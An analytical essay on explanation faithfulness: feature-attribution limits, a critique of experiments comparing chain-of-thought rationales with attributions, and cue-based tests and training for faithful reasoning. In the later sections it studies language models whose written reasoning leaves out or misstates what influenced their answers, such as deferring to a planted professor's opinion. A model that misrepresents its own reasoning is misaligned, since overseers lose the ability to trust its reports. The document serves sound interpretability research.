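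Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree and both be right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is 0 and 0 and the input is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The calculation behind SHAP gives each a score of ½, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues think preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the method and the baseline.

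### One score, two opposite predictions

The simplest case has one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Take two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Each model's output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, any complete method must give it a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. But if x grows to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1 and the output of g falls to 0.88. The score is the net change from the baseline, and g peaks before x reaches 1.

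Suppose an observer has to predict whether the output will rise or fall for 100 models, half of them like f and half like g. The observer would get about 50 right by guessing, and seeing the attributions would not improve on that, even with more computing power, because all 100 scores are 1. The predictive gain is therefore zero, even though every attribution is true.

The slope at the input would distinguish f from g, since it is 1 for f and −1 for g. Sundararajan and colleagues show why they don't use it as the score with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the slope is zero, although x accounts for the entire rise from the baseline. They wanted the score to reflect that rise, and completeness guarantees that it does. But the slope is more useful to someone who wants to know what happens if x goes from 2 to 2.1.

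### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same thing can happen with any complete and linear method and any number of features.

They treat the observer's task as a hypothesis test. From the scores alone, the observer has to choose between two claims about how the model behaves near the input, such as that the output rises or falls when a feature grows slightly. The test's sensitivity is the chance that the observer answers "rises" when the output does rise, and its specificity is the chance of answering "falls" when it falls. Both are worst-case figures for the whole class of models under consideration. The theorem is:

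Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and randomly answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which already reaches the limit. Using the scores is therefore not guaranteed to beat random guessing.

The theorem requires a model class rich enough to combine one kind of behaviour near the input with another further away. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and note that neural networks easily qualify. The baseline, or at least some of the reference inputs, must also lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, because otherwise the scores would carry some information about it.

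The idea of the proof is to build two models that behave differently near the input but have identical scores.

1. Choose a feature and two opposite behaviours near the input, one rising and one falling, with the same output at the input itself.
2. Extend each behaviour to a full model by choosing the outputs further away. Adjust these until both models have the same baseline output, as f and g do. A rich class contains both models.
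3. By completeness, the feature has the same score in both models if it is the only one.
4. If there are more features, make each model a sum of separate functions, one per feature, that differ only for the chosen feature. Linearity lets the method score these functions separately, so the other features' scores stay the same too.
5. The observer sees the same list of scores for both models and has to treat them alike. If the observer answers "rises" with probability p, the answer is right for the rising model with probability p and for the falling model with probability 1 − p.

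Even the sign of a score can be the opposite of the feature's local effect on the output. The function 2 − 3x + 2x² equals 2 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so x gets a score of −1, but increasing x to 1.1 raises the output to 1.12.

The theorem shows how little an observer can infer from attribution scores that meet two requirements, completeness and linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both, so Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

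### Advice to applicants and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, advising people on what they could change to get a different decision. Suppose that x is an applicant's savings in tens of thousands of pounds and that a bank lends if the model's output is at least 1.05. The bank refuses an applicant with £10,000, whose output is 1. If the model is f, saving another £1,000 raises the output to 1.1 and gets the loan. But if the model is g, saving £1,000 lowers the output to 0.88, and the applicant would get the loan by spending £1,000 instead, which raises it to 1.08. An applicant who learns only that savings have a score of 1 can't tell whether to save or spend.

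No bank would design g, but a neural network trained on past loans could learn a dip like this if the data included few applicants with savings in that range.

The other use is finding spurious features, such as the snow behind the wolves, which go along with the right answer in the training data but should not influence the model. An auditor might want to know whether the output responds to small changes in the amount of snow. With the function that rises and then stays flat, snow can have a score of 1 at a point where small changes have no effect. A feature can also have a score of 0 where small changes do affect the output. The function x − x² is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so x gets a score of 0, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to −0.11. Common errors in reading attributions, according to *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl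 and von Luxburg, 2024), include believing that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant and that a classifier must be fair if a protected attribute, such as race, has a score of zero.

An auditor may also want to know whether a feature is related to the outcome in the real world, and attributions do not answer that question either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods for giving weight to variables that have no statistical association with the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a model estimates a cat's weight by weighing the cat in its carrier and subtracting the carrier's weight. The carrier's weight is unrelated to the cat's, but the model uses it, so a non-zero score correctly describes the model. The score would mislead only someone who read it as evidence that the two weights are related.

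### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find that out. A single run at x = 1.1 distinguishes f from g. Running the model at many values within a range can show whether a feature matters anywhere in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that repeated runs can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods once the task is well defined.

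Finding an effect by running the model on different inputs takes many runs when the effect is rare or involves several features. If a feature changes the output in only 5% of its range, 60 runs with randomly chosen values will miss the effect about 5% of the time. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five features takes 100,000 runs.

Running the model is only a partial substitute for an explanation. In a prediction test, it reveals the answer to the follow-up question. But people want explanations partly for cases they have not thought of yet, and they cannot run the model on those.

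### Where the theorem leaves room

The theorem shows what can happen in a rich class of models, but this may happen rarely in the models people train. It can happen even in a simple model. In the example, g is quadratic, and its score of 1 and its slope of −1 at the input have opposite signs.

An observer who knows that the model is linear does not have this problem. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so the observer can divide the score by the distance to get the weight, then predict the effect of any change. In the example, a score of 1 over a distance of 1 gives a weight of 1, so the prediction for x = 1.1 is 1.1. If the model is only nearly linear, with a slope that stays between 0.8 and 1.2 from the input onwards, the observer still knows that the output at 1.1 must be between 1.08 and 1.12. Even knowing only that the output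 never falls as savings grow would rule out g, and therefore the advice to spend money.

The theorem also assumes that the observer has only the scores. In most prediction tests, the observer has also seen some of the model's other answers, and one of these may be enough to rule out a candidate function. For example, someone who knew that the output was 1.08 at x = 0.9 could rule out f. So attributions may still have predictive gain in experiments, and heat maps did help people predict the wolf classifier.

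Some questions are closer to what the scores measure. If the applicant asks what would happen with no savings, the score of 1 gives the right answer for both f and g, because the output would fall by 1. The scores are less reliable for this kind of question when features interact. In the model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, setting the second number back to 0 also lowers the output by 1, but Integrated Gradients gave that number a score of 0 and SHAP gave it ½.

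### Were these attributions ever faithful?

One could object that none of this concerns faithful explanations, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients never described the model's reasoning. This is a strong objection. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give the same scores to any two networks that have the same output for every input, however differently the networks compute it. The two programs for summing whole numbers would get identical scores under this rule although their steps differ, so scores that follow the rule cannot describe the steps inside a model.

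Bordt and colleagues regard attributions as statistics that summarise a function, much as an average summarises a set of incomes, and say that a given statistic has to be shown separately to be faithful or useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly argues that Shapley values, despite their mathematical properties, are not a natural answer to what people want from explanations.

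If a faithful explanation must describe the model's steps, the objection succeeds, and the theorem gives no example of a faithful explanation that fails to help an observer predict. But a score of 1 is still a true statement about how the model's output depends on x, even if an observer cannot use it to make predictions. A predictive gain of zero is therefore no evidence that an attribution is false.

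Being correct by definition, describing the process and being complete about behaviour are three different properties of an explanation. A SHAP score is correct by definition if it is calculated properly for the chosen baseline. It describes the process only if it matches how the model reached its answer. An explanation is complete about behaviour if an observer could use it to work out the model's outputs for other inputs. This is close to what Mills and colleagues mean by completeness, but has little to do with completeness in SHAP, which only requires the scores to add up to the right total. The formula for g is complete about behaviour, so anyone who has it can predict 0.88.

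The theorem assumes that the scores are correct by definition and proves that they may still describe behaviour near the input incompletely. It has no bearing on whether they describe the process.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with equivalent predictions could have quite different attributions, especially if the models were of different types, such as a decision tree and a linear model. This is consistent with the rule about identical networks, because models can agree on the available data and differ elsewhere. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both run the model on inputs between the baseline and the real case, where such differences can affect the attributions.

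A word cannot be increased by 10% as a number can, so the theorem does not apply directly to attributions for text, but a similar problem can arise. Suppose two language models both answer "Arthur Woolf" when the question gives the year 1805, and both become equally unsure when the year is missing. A method that compares each model's answers with and without the year will give "1805" the same high score in both. If the question gives 1804 instead, one model might say the passage does not give an answer, while the other might still answer "Arthur Woolf". An observer who reads that the model "mainly relies on" the year learns something true about both models but cannot tell which answer to expect when the year changes.

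## What the gap between chain-of-thought and attribution shows

In Hong and Roth's experiment, an observer predicted the answers of three language models considerably better after reading their chain-of-thought rationales than after reading feature attributions. But the observer apparently made its predictions without the passage, which gave an advantage to any explanation that described it, so the better predictions don't establish that the rationales are more faithful.

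The questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have an answer in a Wikipedia passage and others only look as if they do. The correct reply to an unanswerable question is "NA". In one of the 1,204 pairs, the original question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015. According to the passage, it proclaimed itself a caliphate in 2014, so the question has no answer. The follow-up question is what type of group it is, which the passage states. A faithful account of how a model handled the date would not need to mention the type of group.

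The target models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy, counting only exact matches with the target model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought rationale | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top attributed sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence plus top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
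| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chain-of-thought rationales beat the best attribution format by 7.1 points for Llama, 8.5 for Mistral and 7.6 for Qwen. Llama's rationales were shorter than the top-sentence explanations, averaging 31 words against 36, so length does not explain their advantage. For Llama, the rationales corrected 332 of the observer's predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong, while the top sentences corrected 265 and made 61 wrong.

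The lower rows make it hard to treat these gains as measures of faithfulness. Post-hoc rationales did much worse than the attributed sentences, even though the models wrote the rationales themselves. The same attribution method also appears useful when the text names a sentence but not when it names a word.

Hong and Roth do not report the observer's accuracy without explanations, so nobody can calculate the normalized gain from their figures. They also give no margins of error for the gains in the table.

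### An observer without the passage

The paper is inconsistent about whether the observer saw the passage. The prompts in the appendix leave it out, but the formula for the test includes it among the observer's inputs. Hong and Roth promise to release their code, which should resolve the inconsistency.

One of their examples suggests that the prompts are right. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the observer predicted that the model would answer 1890. According to the target model's rationale, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. An observer who had read the passage would probably not have guessed 1890.

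Once it had the rationale, the observer correctly predicted "NA". But the rationale had nearly revealed the answer by stating that the office in the follow-up question was not in the passage. That statement would have helped the observer just as much if it had played no part in how the model reached its first answer.

In another example, the follow-up question is who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. The observer first predicted "El Temür". It then read a rationale in which Kusala died after a banquet with Tugh Temür, supposedly poisoned by El Temür. The observer changed its prediction to "NA", presumably because the victim in the rationale was Kusala. The target model answered "El Temür". The observer seems to have learned something true about the passage from the rationale and, as a result, overestimated how carefully the model would read the question.

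Hong and Roth partly controlled for this by replacing Llama's top sentence with one chosen at random. Over three random draws, the average gain was 4.5 points, about a quarter of the 16.9 points from the attributed sentence. When they used the top three sentences instead of one, the average gain across the three models rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Mistral's gain rose from 9.9 to 16.4, only two points below the gain from its chain-of-thought rationales. The gap between the two kinds of explanation therefore depends partly on how many sentences the experimenter includes.

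The random control shows that the method chooses more useful sentences than chance would, but not why they are useful. The top sentence will often be the one that answers the original question, and a reader who had never run the model could find it by looking for the words "patented" and "1805". Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 resemble answerable ones, so both questions in a pair will sometimes concern the same sentence. A stricter control would use the sentence that shares the most words with the question. If that sentence helped observers as much as the attributed one, the gain would not depend on measuring what influenced the model.

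Rationales can also describe what the passage leaves out, while the template "The model mainly relies on the sentence" can only point to something that is there. This matters when observers must predict whether the model will reply "NA". After reading Llama's chain-of-thought rationales, the two observers, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, agreed in 77% of cases on whether Llama would reply "NA", compared with 40% after reading the top sentence. Agreement fell to 17% for the fluent rewrites, largely because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "NA" far more often than GPT-5-mini. When an explanation does not help observers judge whether a question has an answer, their predictions seem to depend on their own tendencies.

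### Another model's reasoning also beats the attributions

Hong and Roth also ran a swap test, in which the observer read one model's chain-of-thought rationale and predicted another model's answer. The table lists their figures by target model, alongside the gain from that model's own top sentence.

| Target model | Own rationale | Swapped rationales | Share of gain kept | Own top sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
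| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral's), 22.8 (Qwen's) | 79%, 95% | 16.9 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama's), 17.4 (Qwen's) | 89%, 95% | 9.9 |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama's), 21.8 (Mistral's) | 90%, 98% | 14.7 |

Hong and Roth illustrate the loss from swapping rationales by comparing the 24.0 points that Llama's rationales gain for Llama with the 18.2 points they gain on average for the other two models. That comparison changes the target model as well as the match between model and rationale. By this measure, Mistral's rationales would seem to describe the other models better than they describe Mistral, since they gain 19.0 points for Llama and 21.8 for Qwen but only 18.4 for Mistral. When the target model is held fixed, its own rationale always gains the most, by a margin of 0.4 to 5.0 points.

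Even this difference may be an overestimate, because Mayne and colleagues restricted the swaps to models that had given the same original answer, and Hong and Roth do not mention doing so.

In all six swaps, the other model's rationales helped more than the target model's own top sentence. Qwen's rationales, for example, improved predictions of Llama's answers by 5.9 points more than Llama's attributions did, which is 84% of the gap between Llama's own rationales and its attributions. At least 71% of the gap remained in five swaps, but 29% remained when Mistral's rationales replaced Llama's.

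Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than self-knowledge, such as facts about the passage or a way of reading it that the models share. As in Mayne and colleagues' test, this gives no reason to call the rationales false, but it removes the main reason to think they beat the attributions because each model was reporting on itself.

The part of the gain specific to one model would be a fairer basis for comparing the two kinds of explanation. For rationales, it is the 0.4 to 5.0 points above. Nobody can calculate it for attributions, because Hong and Roth did not report a swap in which the observer read one model's top sentence and predicted another's answers. If the three models rely on different sentences, attributions might contain more model-specific information than rationales do.

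### One attribution, several scores

The gap changes a great deal when the experimenter presents the same attribution differently. It should not change much if it came from the attributions being less true.

The top-word version includes the whole top sentence and adds the word the method ranked most important, such as "Arthur". An observer that ignored the added word would do exactly as well as before, but the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 8.9, and the gain for Qwen from 14.7 to 8.8. Hong and Roth do not establish why. The extra word may have distracted the observer from the rest of the sentence, or led it to predict the same word in the next answer.

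GPT-4o-mini wrote the fluent version by combining the question, the model's answer, and the selected sentence and word into one readable sentence. With this version, Llama gained only 1.7 points. Hong and Roth take this as a sign that usefulness depends more on the information an explanation provides than on its fluency. But the rewriting can also remove information. The rewritten sentence about Arthur Woolf, for example, keeps his engine but drops the method he invented in 1804, so it would not help with a follow-up question about that method. The low score therefore does not isolate the effect of wording, but it does show how far a score can fall when the attribution method selects the same text.

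Changing the observer had a similar effect. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's top sentences was 3.9 points instead of 16.9. The gain from its chain-of-thought rationales fell much less, so the gap between the two doubled from 7 points to 14. Adding the top word no longer reduced the gain from the sentences, which stayed at 3.9 points. Changing the observer cannot have made the attributions less faithful.

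Rationales still came first for both observers, but given these results, we can't infer anything about the model from the size of their lead.

### Students that can read the passage

Hong and Roth also used Pruthi and colleagues' design, in which the observer trains on explanations but predicts without them. Hong and Roth's observer, or student, was Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller language model. They compared it with a copy trained only on answers. Both read the passage and the follow-up question.

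The attributions no longer helped. Training on the top sentences changed the student's accuracy by −1.0 points for Llama, zero for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. We would expect this if the sentences had helped GPT-5-mini mainly by showing it part of a passage it lacked, because the student already had the whole passage. The result also fits the small gains that Poché and colleagues found for several kinds of explanation when observers could read the text the model had classified.

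The attributions may also have failed because the student had to learn to write the explanations rather than read them. Learning to write "The model mainly relies on the sentence" and then copy a sentence may teach a small model very little, even if it copies the right sentence every time. So the attributions' failure in this test is not evidence that they were false.

Chain-of-thought rationales raised the student's accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Hong and Roth argue that leaked answers alone are unlikely to explain this, since the student had no rationale to copy from when it was tested. But rationales can also teach a student to read better. For example, a student might learn from Llama's rationales to check whether the dates in a question match those in the passage. It would then give more correct answers, which would match Llama's wherever Llama is also correct.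 It might have learned the same habit from Qwen's rationales. Swapping in another model's rationales during training could test this, but Hong and Roth report swaps only for the observer that reads rationales directly.

The ranking was also less stable here. For Mistral, post-hoc rationales gained 4.3 points, slightly more than chain-of-thought rationales. With GPT-5-mini as the observer, they had gained 15.5 points less than chain-of-thought rationales.

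### Three prompts, perhaps three answers

A model can answer the same question differently depending on whether it reasons first. Hong and Roth used a different prompt for each kind of explanation. For the attributions, the model gave a short answer without reasoning first.

They do not state which prompt produced the follow-up answers that the observer had to predict. Suppose the follow-up asks who patented the engine in 1804. A model that answers directly might say "Arthur Woolf", but if the same model reasons step by step, it might notice the wrong date and reply "NA". A rationale that distinguishes 1805 from 1804 would lead an observer to predict "NA", which would be correct only if the model had reasoned about the follow-up before answering.

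If the models reasoned before answering the follow-ups, the chain-of-thought rationales had an advantage, because they came from the same procedure as the answers to be predicted, while the attributions explained a different one. If the models answered directly, the attributions had the advantage, and it is more impressive that the rationales still predicted the answers better. Without knowing how the models answered, we cannot say how much of the gap comes from the match between prompts.

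The prompts also differ in how they handle questions without answers. Both rationale prompts include an instruction to reply "NA" to these, but the input format given for the attributions contains only the passage, the question and the word "Answer". For some questions, the rationale may therefore explain why the model replied "NA" while the attribution explains why it gave a name.

Empty or incomplete rationales may also have widened the gap between the two kinds of rationale. Hong and Roth mention that the models produced some, but not how many there were of each kind. An empty explanation gives an observer no information, so its failure to help is evidence about the output format, not about whether the model can describe its reasoning.

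### Yes-or-no questions without a passage

An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did not find the large advantage for chain-of-thought rationales over post-hoc ones. It used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The target models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. The study did not include attributions, so its results apply only to the two kinds of rationale.

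Each question had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three, and the other four came from fixed types of edits: replacing a key term, changing a word such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption behind the question. The observers were GPT-3.5-turbo, the stronger GPT-4.1, and 28 student volunteers.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, chain-of-thought rationales raised accuracy by 30.2 points on average and post-hoc rationales by 31.5. For GPT-4.1, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6. In the later experiment, by contrast, the chain-of-thought rationales were ahead by 15 to 21 points.

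One likely reason is that StrategyQA questions come without a passage. The target model is given no text that observers lack, so a rationale that cites evidence step by step gives them less new information. But the target models, questions, prompts and observers also differed, so the contrast cannot show which difference mattered. It does show that chain-of-thought rationales do not always help more than post-hoc ones.

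The two language-model observers could decline to guess, and the scoring counted this as a wrong prediction, so some of the large gains may come from more frequent guessing. In the test of GPT-4's chain-of-thought rationales with follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5-turbo guessed in 44.2% of cases without the rationales and was right in 80.8% of those, for an overall accuracy of 35.8%. With the rationales, it guessed in 77.2% of cases and was right in 85.4% of those, for an overall accuracy of 65.9%.

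The observer's accuracy rose by 30.1 points with the rationales. If it had guessed as often as it did with them but been no better at guessing, its accuracy would have been 62.4%, so 26.6 of the 30.1 points come from guessing more often. Some of that improvement is probably real, since the rationales may have given the observer good reason to guess. But random guessing would also have got half of the declined questions right. If we credit the observer with half of them both with and without the rationales, its accuracy rises from 63.7% to 77.3%, a gain of 13.6 points.

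The volunteers had to guess every time. When they read GPT-4's rationales of both kinds, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gives this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

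Nobody has repeated the later experiment's comparison with human observers. The volunteers gained little from rationales that helped both language models, so people might gain far less than 24 points from the SQuAD rationales and might rank the six formats differently.

### Claims about steps and claims about influence

Even without these problems, an experiment could not use predictive gain to decide which kind of explanation is truer, because an attribution is a claim about what influenced the answer, while a rationale, read as an account of the model, is a claim about the steps that produced it. In the Woolf case, the attribution implies that the model would probably have answered differently without the sentence about him, and the rationale implies that the model compared the dates.

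The attribution and the rationale can each be true without the other. If the model finds the sentence about Woolf but ignores the dates and copies the name nearest to the word "patented", the attribution is true and the rationale is false. If the model does compare the dates, but the attribution method, which relies on approximations, ranks the wrong sentence first, only the rationale is true. In both cases, an observer predicting who invented something else in the passage might find the rationale more useful, simply because it mentioned the right name.

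The two claims need different evidence. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, which introduced the attribution method, tests its scores by removing the highest-ranked words and measuring how much the probability of the original output falls. One test used an earlier language model, Flan-T5-Large, on SQuAD. Hong and Roth do not report such a test for their three models, so we don't know how accurate the attributions in their experiment were. Removing words from the passage also wouldn't show whether the model compared the dates, because a model that needs the sentence for Woolf's name would be affected either way.

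Self-explanations can be less faithful than attributions when researchers test influence directly. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found this when comparing attributions with models' prompted explanations on three text classification datasets. Both identified important words in the input, so a single test could rank them. The result does not carry over to chain-of-thought rationales, which mostly make a different sort of claim.

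An attribution may also be less useful than a rationale just because it claims less. For example, "the model relies on this sentence" doesn't specify what the model does with the sentence. The impossibility theorem is a reminder that being less useful for this reason does not make an attribution false.

### Which conclusions the gap supports

Hong and Roth themselves warn that explanations which improve prediction may still differ in faithfulness. Their results support the following conclusions to different degrees.

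| Claim | Do the experiments support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought rationales helped GPT-5-mini more than the attribution texts did on these SQuAD questions | Yes | They led for all three target models, and for Llama with DeepSeek-R1 as well |
| A quoted sentence helped GPT-5-mini more than a single word | Yes | The difference was 11 to 17 points |
| The attributed sentence carries more useful information than a random sentence | Partly | It gained 12.5 points more, but only Llama was tested, and a reader might find the same sentence without running the model |
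| Chain-of-thought rationales contain information specific to the model that wrote them | Partly | Each model's own rationales beat the swapped ones, by 0.4 to 5.0 points, but differences in the original answers might explain this |
| Chain-of-thought rationales are generally more useful than post-hoc ones | No | They did slightly worse on StrategyQA |
| Chain-of-thought rationales are more faithful than attributions | No | Rationales from other models also beat the attributions, and neither experiment tested whether the models followed the stated steps |
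| The attributions are unfaithful | No | Their gain for Llama ranged from 1.7 to 16.9 points as the wording around the selected sentence changed, and neither experiment tested whether that sentence influenced the answer |

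## Tests that connect prediction to process

A gain in prediction can still be evidence that an explanation is faithful. How much it counts depends on how likely the same gain would have been if the explanation were unfaithful. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison:

Likelihood ratio = probability of a gain if the explanation is faithful / probability of a gain if it is unfaithful

After a gain, the odds that the explanation is faithful equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

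Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being faithful. On an easy test, 80% of faithful explanations would help an observer predict the model's behavior, but so would 70% of unfaithful ones. If the explanation helps, the probability that it is faithful rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. On a stricter test, 70% of faithful explanations and 20% of unfaithful ones would help, so the same result would raise the probability to about 78%.

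| | Easy test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations that produce a gain | 80% | 70% |
| Unfaithful explanations that produce a gain | 70% | 20% |
| Probability of faithfulness after a gain | 53% | 78% |
| Probability of faithfulness after no gain | 40% | 27% |

Repeating the easy test is a poor substitute for the stricter one. Five independent gains on the easy test would raise the probability to 66%, but repeated gains are rarely independent. If a false explanation helped the first time because it quoted the passage, it will probably help the next four times too.

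In the loan example, better predictions on the original files, with the postcodes visible, were weak evidence of faithfulness because the false explanation improved predictions almost as much as the true one. Switching the postcodes made the test much stricter because only the true explanation then improved predictions. Controls for leaked answers, task priors and swapped explanations serve the same purpose by exposing gains that an unfaithful explanation could also have produced.

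### Questions on which rival explanations disagree

The most direct way to make a test stricter is to choose questions on which the stated reason and competing explanations predict different answers. A follow-up about Arthur Woolf's nationality cannot show whether the model compared dates or just picked the nearest name, because the model should answer "British" either way. But if the year in the original question is changed to 1804, only a model that compares dates should call the question unanswerable.

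*Can LLMs Introspect?* applies this idea to experiments in which models try to detect tampering with their internal activity. In Lindsey's original design, every trial was either normal or altered, so a model that detected anything unusual would do as well as one that detected the tampering itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting oddness in general.

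To distinguish between competing explanations of a model's answer, experimenters often add a cue to the question, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Suppose the model answers B to a legal question and its rationale gives only legal arguments. If those arguments determined the answer, the model should still answer B when the experimenter deletes the professor's opinion. If the model deferred to the professor, it may switch to A. Because the cue is unrelated to the law, knowing the law does not help an observer tell whether it affected the answer.

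Hase and Potts made such cues point to the wrong answer 80% of the time and used questions with only two options, so every changed answer moved either towards the cue or away from it. For one set of cues, gpt-oss-120b answered differently with the cue than without it in 35% of cases. Its answers also differed 4% of the time between two runs of the same question without a cue, so perhaps one in nine of these changes was due to chance. For a weaker set of cues, where 16% of answers changed, chance could have accounted for one in four changes.

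Cue tests also have trouble with rationales that leave things out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that, in some models, more than half of the rationales that a cue test flags as unfaithful count as faithful on other measures. Those measures can also be wrong, but if condensed, faithful rationales often omit a cue, an omission has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it first appears. A cue test also shows only whether the cue mattered, and a model that ignored the professor could still have invented its legal arguments.

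### Training models to be predictable

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that lets an observer predict the models' answers. They call the method Counterfactual Simulation Training.

1. The experimenter pairs each question with a follow-up. For a question with a cue, the follow-up is the same question without it. For a general question, a language model writes a related one, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
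2. The target model reasons about and answers both questions.
3. An observer reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the follow-up. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts to get the observer to predict correctly.
5. The target model trains towards reasoning that passed and away from reasoning that failed. Cases in which the reasoning changed the observer's prediction for better or worse get extra weight.

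The whole cycle runs for up to six rounds.

For the general questions, Hase and Potts looked for follow-ups that the observer and the target model answered differently. This makes it hard for an observer to succeed by solving the problem itself, as Poché and colleagues' observers seem to have done. Such follow-ups were scarce for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the training did not improve prediction on its general questions.

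The training worked well on cue questions. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the observer catches and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone, so an observer who always predicts "no influence" scores zero. For gpt-oss-120b, the score on MMLU rose by about 35 points. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, observers caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Observers who saw only the answers did not improve, so the improvement must have come from the reasoning text. The benefit also extended to cues and datasets that the model had not trained on.

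On general questions, observers improved by about 2 points, though not all of that came from the reasoning. The predictive gain rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on a set of questions about justice. On two other datasets, observers without the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become easier to predict.

The training also did little to improve the score on cues against an option, such as a comment in the question marking it as incorrect. For the largest Qwen3 model, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option but only from 53% to 57% on these dissuading cues, even though the model had trained on the same four dissuading cues and learned those examples perfectly. Hase and Potts suspect this is because language models handle negation badly. Whatever the reason, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training taught the model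 to report whatever had influenced it.

In another experiment, the cue appeared in the follow-up question instead of the original. The model then had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it, without being told which cue to discuss. This may also explain the small improvement on general questions, since a model cannot predict which of its many reasons the next question will depend on.

Training a model to predict its own answers may transfer more widely than training it to write predictable reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* trained two Qwen models on thousands of prompt edits, none involving a planted hint, and both became much better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer. For predictable reasoning, Hase and Potts found no such transfer between general questions and cues. But the two skills are different, and a model that can judge the effect of an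 edit when asked may still leave that effect out of its reasoning.

### Reasoning rewritten after the answer

The rewriting step shows a problem with calling reasoning faithful whenever the observer predicts correctly. The rewriter sees both questions and both of the target model's answers. If the cue changed the answer, the rewriter is told to argue strongly for the answer the model gave without the cue, then attribute a change of mind to the cue. The rewritten reasoning cannot have produced the model's original answer, because the model had already given that answer.

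In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a man starts a fire in a restaurant toilet as a diversion so he can leave without paying. The question is why he would be guilty of arson, and according to the prompt, a Stanford professor favours option B, recklessness. Before training, Qwen3-235B gave a legal argument for B. After training, it argued for option A, wrote that it would defer to the professor, and answered B.

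The trained model's explanation contains two claims. The first is that the professor's opinion changed the answer, which the experiment tested by removing the opinion. The second is that the model initially chose A by legal reasoning, then deferred to the professor and answered B. An observer's predictions cannot confirm the second claim, because a model that chose B immediately on reading the professor's name would also answer A with the opinion removed.

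In defence of the method, the rewritten texts are only training material. The trained model writes its reasoning before the answer, so that reasoning can affect the answer, which the rewritten texts could not do. If the model now works through the law, reaches A and then defers to the professor, training has made the account true by changing the model's process to match it. But the model may have learned only to write out these steps while the professor's name determines the answer from the start.

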